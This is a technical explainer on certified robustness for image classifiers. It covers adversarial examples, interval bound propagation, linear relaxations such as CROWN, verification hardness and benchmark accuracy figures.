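# Certified training and provably robust neural network architectures

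## What it means to certify that a network resists small input changes

Certified training is a family of methods for producing neural networks whose predictions provably stay the same when someone changes the input slightly. A related approach pursues the same goal by building networks from layers that can magnify an input change only by a known factor. Both were developed mainly for image classifiers, to address the problem that small input changes can alter the predictions of many ordinarily trained networks.

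An adversarial example is an input that looks normal to a person but that the network gets wrong because someone has altered it by a small, carefully chosen amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of work in the field, traces the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Such changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so a network can do well on randomly corrupted inputs and still fail against an attacker who searches for them. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken a good number of them. A proof of robustness would end this cycle,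 at least for the attacks it covers.

### Robustness at a point

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, and ε is its radius.

The meaning of a certificate depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a cube around x. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker shift all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour picture from a standard ten-class dataset) at once, each by up to two brightness levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so the allowed inputs form a ball, and the attacker can change a few coordinates a lot or many coordinates a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and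 Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which it is also ε-robust. This is the number one would like to have, and for most networks nobody can compute it. Two measurable numbers bracket it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still gets right after the best attacks tried. A better attack might break more of them, so this figure can only err on the high side. Certified accuracy is the share that the network gets right and for which someone has a proof of robustness at radius ε. The proof method may fail on inputs that are in fact robust, so this figure can only err on the low side:

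certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack causes it to misclassify 300 of those, and a proof method certifies 350. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%, because the attack could not break the other 150 images and the proof method could not certify them.

A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and that prediction is certified, the network is guaranteed to make the same mistake on every nearby image. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the network is used, and that no current method comes close to this. Certified accuracy can measure correctness as well as stability only because test sets have labels.

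Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A two-class linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify but may not be robust. The distance from an input x to its decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and this distance is an exact ℓ2 certificate. If the distances are tiny, the certificates are valid but almost useless. The field aims to get both properties in one network.

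### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, δ is the attacker's change and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Driving the inner maximum close to zero would amount to a guarantee if it could be computed, but it usually can't be for all but small networks. The two main schools of robust training use different substitutes for it.

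Adversarial training puts in an attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point near x, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside, and repeats. For ℓ∞ changes the step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the cube. The network then trains on the attacked inputs in place of the originals.

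To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, a record at the time. But they granted that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient search does not find. A guarantee has to rule out such points, which their experiment cannot do.

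Certified training puts in a bound from the other side. A bounding method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out how a sound method yields a loss. For each wrong class, take the score of the correct class minus the score of that wrong class. The method computes a number below which this difference cannot fall anywhere in the allowed set. The usual classification loss rises as these differences shrink, so feeding in all the lower bounds at once gives a "verified loss" that no allowed input can exceed. The true worst case therefore sits between two computable quantities:

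loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss itself is small. Certified training provides that guarantee when it makes an upper bound small. However, if the bounds are loose, training penalises the network for outputs that no allowed input could produce, and the network loses accuracy as it adjusts to avoid them.

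### Exact verification and why it is hard

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the correct class keeps a positive lead over every other class throughout the allowed set. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier only computes a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one leaves the result unknown, because either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose.

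One might hope to use complete verifiers everywhere and forget about slack. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explained why this will not work in general. They considered networks of ReLU neurons, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into 0, and argued that deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the classic hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU evaluates a clause,

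clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. Negation is 1 − q. Add up the outputs of all n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when every clause holds. A program that could quickly tell whether any input drives the network's output to n would quickly solve 3-SAT.

The published proof of NP-completeness had two gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to keep each one close to 0 or 1 also allows ½. The argument that the problem is in NP also didn't limit how many digits a solution might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed both parts of the proof, so the result stands, and showed that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. Deciding whether a property holds for every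 input is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks four neurons wide.

Approximate verification is also computationally hard. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would.

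These results all concern the worst-case network, though. More usefully, Sälzer and Lange also show that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Once we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is just a linear function, and linear programming can solve the problem. The hard part is guessing these signs, but many neurons need no guess. If a neuron's input stays between 0.2 and 0.9 over the whole allowed set, the neuron is always on and behaves linearly. If its input stays between −0.9 and −0.2, the neuron is always off. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can be either negative or positive within the allowed set, requires a guess. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about 10¹⁵ for k = 50.

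Most modern complete verifiers use branch and bound to try to avoid checking every on/off combination of the unstable neurons. The verifier first computes a fast incomplete bound. If the result is inconclusive, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two parts, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Each part carries an extra constraint, so the bounds tighten and other neurons may become stable. The verifier discards every part whose lower bound is positive and has a proof when no parts remain. It stops early if it finds a real counterexample.

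A toy case shows the mechanism. Let the correct class lead by

m(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are unstable. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so a bound that treats them separately gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. Now split on the first neuron. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is always off and m ≥ 0.5. If x ≤ 0, the first is off and again m ≥ 0.5. The cheap bound failed because it allowed both neurons to reach 1 together, which no single x can bring about, and one split was enough to remove that impossible case.

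A verifier can also split the input region. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that this works very well on small problems with few inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting on neurons as far more efficient for images, which have thousands of inputs.

### Why the network itself has to change

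Katz and colleagues verified 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and found that their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs. Verifiers have improved considerably since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. One of the main benchmarks used image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allowed about 100 seconds per query on average. Another used a network with 138 million parameters, but it had only 18 queries, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel.

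Ladner and colleagues note a limitation of the proofs that applies even at these sizes: many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in finite precision, so an input extremely close to the boundary can change class depending on how the computation is carried out.

A network trained in the ordinary way is hard to verify partly because of its size and partly because its training does nothing to make it easy to bound. Slack in one layer's bounds carries into the next and grows, and looser bounds force a verifier to treat more neurons as unstable. As a result, Li and colleagues write, verification of such networks either runs for a very long time or returns trivial bounds.

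Adversarial training helps only to a limited extent with certification. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, but that most incomplete verifiers cannot, and the complete ones do not scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of vision transformers, a common modern architecture, trained mainly with PGD. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers limited the networks to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and used only an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The PGD-only network classified about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

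Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a majority vote that can be certified without analysing the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base classifier returns the top class with probability p under this noise and the runner-up with probability q, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They also proved that p and q alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Because the base classifier can be any size, the method could be applied to ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, where it achieved 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. But nobody can compute p and q exactly for a neural network, so each certificate relies on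 sampling and holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, accepted a 0.1% chance of error each time, and needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate takes less computation, but still took 100 forward passes in their fast setting.

A deterministic guarantee that takes only a forward pass or two to compute requires a network whose outputs are easy to bound. One way to get such a network is to train it by minimising a verified loss, which favours weights that make quickly computed bounds tight and leave few neurons unstable. Another is to design the architecture so that each layer can amplify a change in its input only by a fixed amount, in which case the top class's lead over the other classes directly gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

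## Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a verified loss. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and passes them through the network layer by layer. Two groups turned it into a training method in 2018. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) builds on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values instead of single ones. Its system, DiffAI, can propagate intervals, also called boxes, as well as tighter shapes that take longer to compute. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses only boxes but changes the loss and the training schedule. With those changes, boxes gave better results than more precise bounds on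 most of the tasks in the paper, even though they are the loosest bounds available.

Because the bounds take little compute, they also made it possible to train larger networks. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) reports that the first attempts at provable training had reached at most two convolutional layers. It used DiffAI to train standard image classifiers with 34 and 100 layers.

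### How a box passes through a network

For an ℓ∞ threat model the set of allowed inputs is already a box. Its centre μ is the original image, and its half-width r is ε for every pixel. A linear layer (convolutions included) computes Wz + b, and the box becomes

new centre = Wμ + b
new half-width = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because each input may sit at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest. Take a neuron that computes 2z₁ − 3z₂ from two inputs that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The centre is 2(0.5) − 3(0.5) = −0.5, the half-width is 2(0.1) + 3(0.1) = 0.5, and the output lies between −1 and 0. For this one neuron the interval is exact: the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 give −1, and 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.

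A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper bounds of its input gives the lower and upper bounds of its output. The same holds for any other activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

At the output, each class has an interval for its score, or logit. IBP assembles a pessimistic set of scores by giving the correct class y its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. If the correct class still wins, the prediction is certified. For training, the usual cross-entropy loss on these worst-case logits is the verified loss:

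verified loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(upper bound of class i − lower bound of class y)), summed over all i ≠ y

Gowal and colleagues tightened this bound by subtracting one class's row of final-layer weights from the other's before passing the box through. When the two scores are bounded separately, a neuron in the last hidden layer that affects both can be high for one class and low for the other, which is impossible in practice. Subtracting first rules this out. On a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this lowered the share of uncertified test images by 3.88 percentage points when they trained with a simpler loss than cross-entropy.

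The whole computation is about as much work as two extra forward passes. On one graphics card, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds for an ordinary pass through the MNIST training set with their small network. The same pass took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with a method that computes tighter bounds from linear relaxations.

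### Where the slack comes from

The bounds are exact for a single neuron, but they can fail badly with only two. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), for x between −1 and 1

Neither ReLU receives a negative input here, so f(x) = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for every allowed x. IBP bounds the first neuron by [1, 3] and the second by [0, 2]. The smallest difference is then 1 − 2 = −1 and the largest is 3 − 0 = 3, so IBP returns [−1, 3]. But f could only reach −1 if x were −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. IBP allows this combination because it computes a separate interval for each neuron and does not account for how the neurons vary together. If f were the correct class's score minus another class's score, IBP could not certify that the correct class scores higher, even though the difference is always 1.

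The error compounds with depth. If a second copy of the same network takes the interval [−1, 3] as input, its two neurons lie in [1, 5] and [0, 4]. Its output interval is [−3, 5], which is twice as wide as its input, although the true output is still exactly 1. The width doubles with every copy as long as all the neurons stay on. With constants large enough to ensure this in place of 2 and 1, ten copies would turn an input interval of width 2 into an output interval of width 2,048.

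Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, made this precise for deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers without activation functions. With two layers, the smallest box that contains all the true outputs and the box that IBP computes have half-widths

smallest box: |W₂W₁| ε
IBP box: |W₂| |W₁| ε

The formulas differ only in when one takes the absolute values. In the first formula, positive and negative contributions can cancel first. In the example above, the two paths from input to output contribute 1 and −1, so the true half-width is |1 − 1| = 0, while IBP gives |1| + |−1| = 2.

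Propagation tightness is the ratio of the true half-width to the IBP half-width. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when the IBP bounds are very loose. In a freshly initialised network with a hidden layer of d neurons, d paths connect each input to each output, and their contributions have random signs. The true half-width depends on the sum of these contributions, which grows roughly like √d because most of them cancel. The IBP half-width depends on the sum of their absolute values, which grows like d. Tightness therefore falls like 1/√d, and for a hidden layer of 500 neurons it is about 0.056. It also falls exponentially with depth. In a six-layer linear network whose hidden layers all have at least 500 neurons, it is below 0.0002 by the same analysis.

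### How training tightens the bounds

IBP can train networks despite these numbers because the weights adapt to the bound. Two paths that cancel each other contribute nothing to the prediction but still widen the box, so gradient descent can lower the verified loss by removing them. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved under some technical assumptions that reducing the extra loss caused by the box never decreases tightness.

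Gowal and colleagues checked IBP-trained networks with a complete verifier, allowing it ten minutes per image. IBP alone certified nearly as many test images as the complete verifier on MNIST at radius 0.3 (91.8% versus 92.0%) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (31.6% versus 32.0%). The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the complete verifier 50.0%.

To measure tightness in ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues considered a vanishingly small box around each input, for which every neuron is either on or off and the network is linear. On a small MNIST network this estimate stayed within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network:

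| Training method | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training made the bounds hundreds of times tighter relative to the truth, and cost 18 to 27 points of clean accuracy.

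The loss of accuracy has a structural explanation. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for every pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Changing the minus in the example to a plus would satisfy this condition, and IBP would then return the exact range of ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(x + 1), which is [1, 5]. Making all weights non-negative is one way to meet the condition, but not the only one. The condition is still severe. Mao and colleagues showed that when it holds and no weights are zero, one row and one column of a d × d product matrix determine almost all of its signs. A designer could therefore freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100. For example, if one pixel raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog", any other pixel that raises "cat" must also raise "dog", so the network cannot tell them apart by having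 the second pixel raise one score and lower the other.

Trained networks only approach this extreme, but they come close enough to lose capacity. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse and concluded that IBP training strongly limits what a network can represent.

Some of this restriction is unnecessary, so researchers call it over-regularisation. Regularisation is any pressure in training that favours simpler networks. When Mao and colleagues varied the radius on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the easier certification that came from IBP's pressure outweighed the lost accuracy at radii of 0.01 and above. At 0.005 and below, the pressure reduced both certified and clean accuracy. Networks can evidently be robust to small changes without nearly exact interval bounds.

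The same analysis suggests favoring width over depth. Extra depth reduces tightness exponentially and extra width only polynomially, so a wide network needs less correction. In experiments with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening a seven-layer network from half to sixteen times its usual width kept raising that share, though by less and less.

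Narrow layers can also loosen interval bounds. If images vary in only k directions, a layer with k neurons can pass on every image without loss, but it can still widen the IBP box. A random compression to k dimensions and back makes the box about 0.64k times as wide as the original when the input has many dimensions. Doubling the width of the usual seven-layer network changed the certified accuracy of plain IBP on CIFAR-10 test images only slightly, from 55.9% to 56.2% at 2/255 and from 34.2% to 34.0% at 8/255.

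### The training recipe

Minimising the verified loss from the start fails because the bounds of an untrained network are nearly meaningless. When Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is the share of test images that show the digit 1, which suggests that the networks gave every image the same label. A constant classifier is perfectly robust and has perfectly tight bounds, so this kind of training can easily produce one.

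Their remedy was to start with ordinary training and introduce the verified loss gradually. They minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss at radius ε)

and changed both ε and κ along the way. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 5,000 steps on clean images alone. Over the next 50,000 steps they raised ε steadily from 0 to its final value and lowered κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. The remaining 45,000 steps used the final values. Growing ε slowly keeps the box small while the network is still learning to classify, and lets the weights adjust before the box widens further. Keeping some weight on the ordinary loss preserves clean accuracy.

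They also found that training with a larger radius than the test radius often made the guarantees generalise better, and on CIFAR-10 they trained with a radius 10% larger. Gradually increasing ε during training is still standard. Kaulen and colleagues report that later researchers considered the gradual change in κ unnecessary, but they reintroduced it as a setting to tune in their own work.

The schedule worked, but the CIFAR-10 runs took 3,200 passes through the training set. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for such long schedules to two problems.

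One problem is that the interval bounds, or boxes, widen rapidly from layer to layer at the start of training. When a box passes through a randomly initialised layer with n inputs per neuron and the ReLUs before it, its average width changes by a factor of (n/2) · E|w|, where E|w| is the average absolute weight. Xavier initialisation, a common default that keeps ordinary signals at a stable size, makes this factor √n/4, so a layer with 32,768 inputs makes the box 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

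This keeps the numbers manageable but does not change propagation tightness, which only training can improve. Mao and colleagues point out that rescaling all the weights in a layer shrinks the true box and the IBP box by the same factor.

The other problem is dead neurons. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is below zero, its output interval is [0, 0], the tightest possible. IBP training therefore tends to switch neurons off, and a network with too many dead neurons has little capacity. Shi and colleagues countered this with batch normalisation (BatchNorm), which shifts and rescales each neuron's input to a stable mean and variance across a batch of images. Centring the inputs near zero gives a better balance of active and inactive neurons. Earlier networks for certified training had used BatchNorm in only some layers, if at all, while Shi and colleagues put it after every linear layer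 except the output.

They also added two penalties while ε was growing. One applies when the average box at some layer becomes much wider than the input box, and the other when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance. Both shrink to zero as ε reaches its target.

Shi and colleagues tested these additions separately and together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With a schedule of 160 passes, plain IBP without BatchNorm certified an average of 30.6% of test images. BatchNorm in every layer raised this to 33.0%. Adding only the new initialisation to BatchNorm lowered it to 32.4%, adding only the two penalties raised it to 33.7%, and adding both raised it to 34.4%. The initialisation seems to help mainly by giving the penalties a better starting point, although Shi and colleagues report that it matters more in deeper networks. Training took about 2.6 hours on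 one graphics card, compared with roughly 45 card-hours for the 3,200-pass schedule. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all state-of-the-art methods use the penalties.

### What plain IBP has achieved

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Shi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 result also involved some adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a method based on linear relaxations remained ahead, with 53.9% against 50.0%. Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at radius 1/255 was 6.1%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Its clean accuracy was 16%, while the same kind of network reached 51% with ordinary training.

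Later researchers often compared new methods with these early figures. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retuned plain IBP with the improvements of Shi and colleagues. They corrected errors in how existing code computed BatchNorm statistics, strengthened the regularisation against overfitting, and certified the networks with a complete verifier. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

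| Task and radius | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | Shi and colleagues, 2021 | Retuned IBP, 2025 | Ordinary training, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 97.8 | 98.8 / 98.0 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3 / 92.0 | 97.7 / 93.1 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2 / 50.0 | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5 / 32.0 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 91.3 |
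| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 48.0 |

Training for robustness barely reduces clean accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduces clean accuracy by nearly half, and the resulting network is certifiably robust on only about a third of the images. Seven years of work on plain IBP raised that certified share by just over three percentage points. The larger gain at 2/255 is probably due in large part to the verifier. Shi and colleagues certified their networks with IBP bounds alone, which fail to certify many robust images at this radius. In the study of propagation tightness, a seven-layer IBP network checked with a complete verifier had already reached 55.9% certified accuracy.

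IBP still underlies most certified training, according to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026). But the strongest methods no longer minimise its verified loss alone. They combine IBP with adversarial training to avoid over-regularisation, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Mao and colleagues found one reason why this can work: how tight training makes the bounds depends mainly on the size of the box passed through the network, and much less on the radius to be certified. Training on a smaller box therefore leaves the network more capacity, but the loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

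## Tighter bounds and why they often train worse networks

Linear relaxations bound neurons with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the information about how neurons vary together that interval bounds discard. They certify far more images than intervals do on ordinarily trained networks. Training with them sometimes works better than training with IBP at small radii, but it usually gives lower certified accuracy at large radii.

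### Enclosing a ReLU between straight lines

Only unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose that the input z of one can lie anywhere between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on this range is a triangle:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, built a training method on this triangle. Allowing every unstable ReLU to take any value in its triangle enlarges the set of reachable outputs to a convex polytope, a body with flat faces. Finding the correct class's smallest lead over a wrong class within this polytope is a linear program. Solving this program for every image and every wrong class would take far too long, so they used the dual problem, where any feasible solution gives a valid lower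 bound on that lead. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network computes a reasonably tight bound.

Their shortcut amounts to keeping one lower line per ReLU, parallel to the upper one:

λz ≤ output ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l)

The triangle becomes a parallelogram. DeepZ, the verifier from Singh's *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses the same shape. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), keeps the upper line but picks whichever lower line encloses less area for each neuron: output ≥ z if u > |l|, and output ≥ 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), is mathematically the same relaxation. A simpler option, hBox, bounds unstable ReLUs by the constants 0 and u, as IBP does, but treats linear layers and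 stable ReLUs exactly.

### Substituting back to the input

Back-substitution uses these lines to find a lower bound on the correct class's lead. It first writes the lead as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input pixels. Setting each pixel to whichever end of its range makes that function smallest gives the bound.

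Contributions that cancel in the real network can now cancel in the bound too. For ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) with x between −1 and 1, IBP returned the interval [−1, 3]. Both neurons are always on, so back-substitution gives (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, which is exact. It can also help with unstable neurons. The lead

m(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

had an interval bound of −0.5 on the same range, and branch and bound needed a split to prove that it stays positive. The upper lines of the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so m ≥ 0.5 without any split, and 0.5 is the true minimum.

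These bounds are slow to compute because each line depends on l and u for its neuron, and computing those tightly takes another back-substitution from that neuron. For a network with L layers of n neurons, the calculation takes on the order of Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier, which had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, took five hours to train on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. The result was good for its time. At radius 0.1, the network had 98.2% clean accuracy and 94.2% certified accuracy, and PGD could only reduce its accuracy to 95.9%.

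### A hybrid of the two bounds

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation with a hybrid called CROWN-IBP. IBP computes l and u for every hidden neuron in a forward pass. A single back-substitution from the output then uses CROWN's lines, which are constructed from those bounds. The back-substitution takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class, or ten passes for CIFAR-10. Full CROWN on seven layers of 1,000 neurons would take on the order of 7,000 passes.

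They trained on a mixture of two lower bounds on the correct class's lead:

β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound)

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains sound. In most experiments, β, the weight on the tighter bound, fell from 1 to 0 while the perturbation radius grew. The tighter bound therefore stabilized early training, and by the end the loss used only the plain IBP bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stayed at 1 throughout.

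Zhang and colleagues compared this hybrid with their own IBP runs on the same large network. The hybrid raised certified accuracy from 91.5% to 93.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 from 44.8% to 54.0% at 2/255 and from 29.2% to 33.1% at 8/255. The gain at 2/255 is partly due to IBP's bounds being weak for verification at that radius. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues' training recipe later gave plain IBP higher certified accuracy than the hybrid, which suggests that a tight bound is not the only way to stabilize early training.

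### The paradox

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, isolated the effect of the bound by training the same small convolutional network on MNIST with one relaxation at a time. They then certified each trained network at radius 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To score tightness, they measured the share of test images each relaxation could certify on an ordinarily trained network as the radius grew. The score is the area under that curve, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

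| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP (R) uses the hybrid bound without gradually switching to IBP. With the switch, the same network reached 86.6%. The IBP figure is the best of ten random seeds, but their mean was 86.1%, so a lucky seed does not explain the ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 29.0% and DeepZ 22.8%, while training with full CROWN ran out of memory. CROWN-IBP (R) beat IBP in one of the six combinations of dataset and network, by 41.1% to 40.4% with a fully connected network for pictures of clothing.

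Whether tighter bounds train worse networks depends on the perturbation radius. On MNIST at radius 0.1, training the convolutional network with DeepZ gave 94.9% certified accuracy, compared with 94.6% for IBP. With a fully connected network, DeepZ reached 92.5% and IBP 89.5%.

Jovanović and colleagues narrowed down the possible causes by proving that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter relaxation could never lead to lower certified robustness. One relaxation is strictly tighter than another if its bounds are tighter for every network and every input. With the best weights for the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does, and its own best weights must do at least as well.

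hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with it gave a worse result. When Jovanović and colleagues checked the IBP-trained network with hBox, it also certified 86.8%. Weights that good for hBox therefore existed, and gradient descent on the hBox loss failed to find them.

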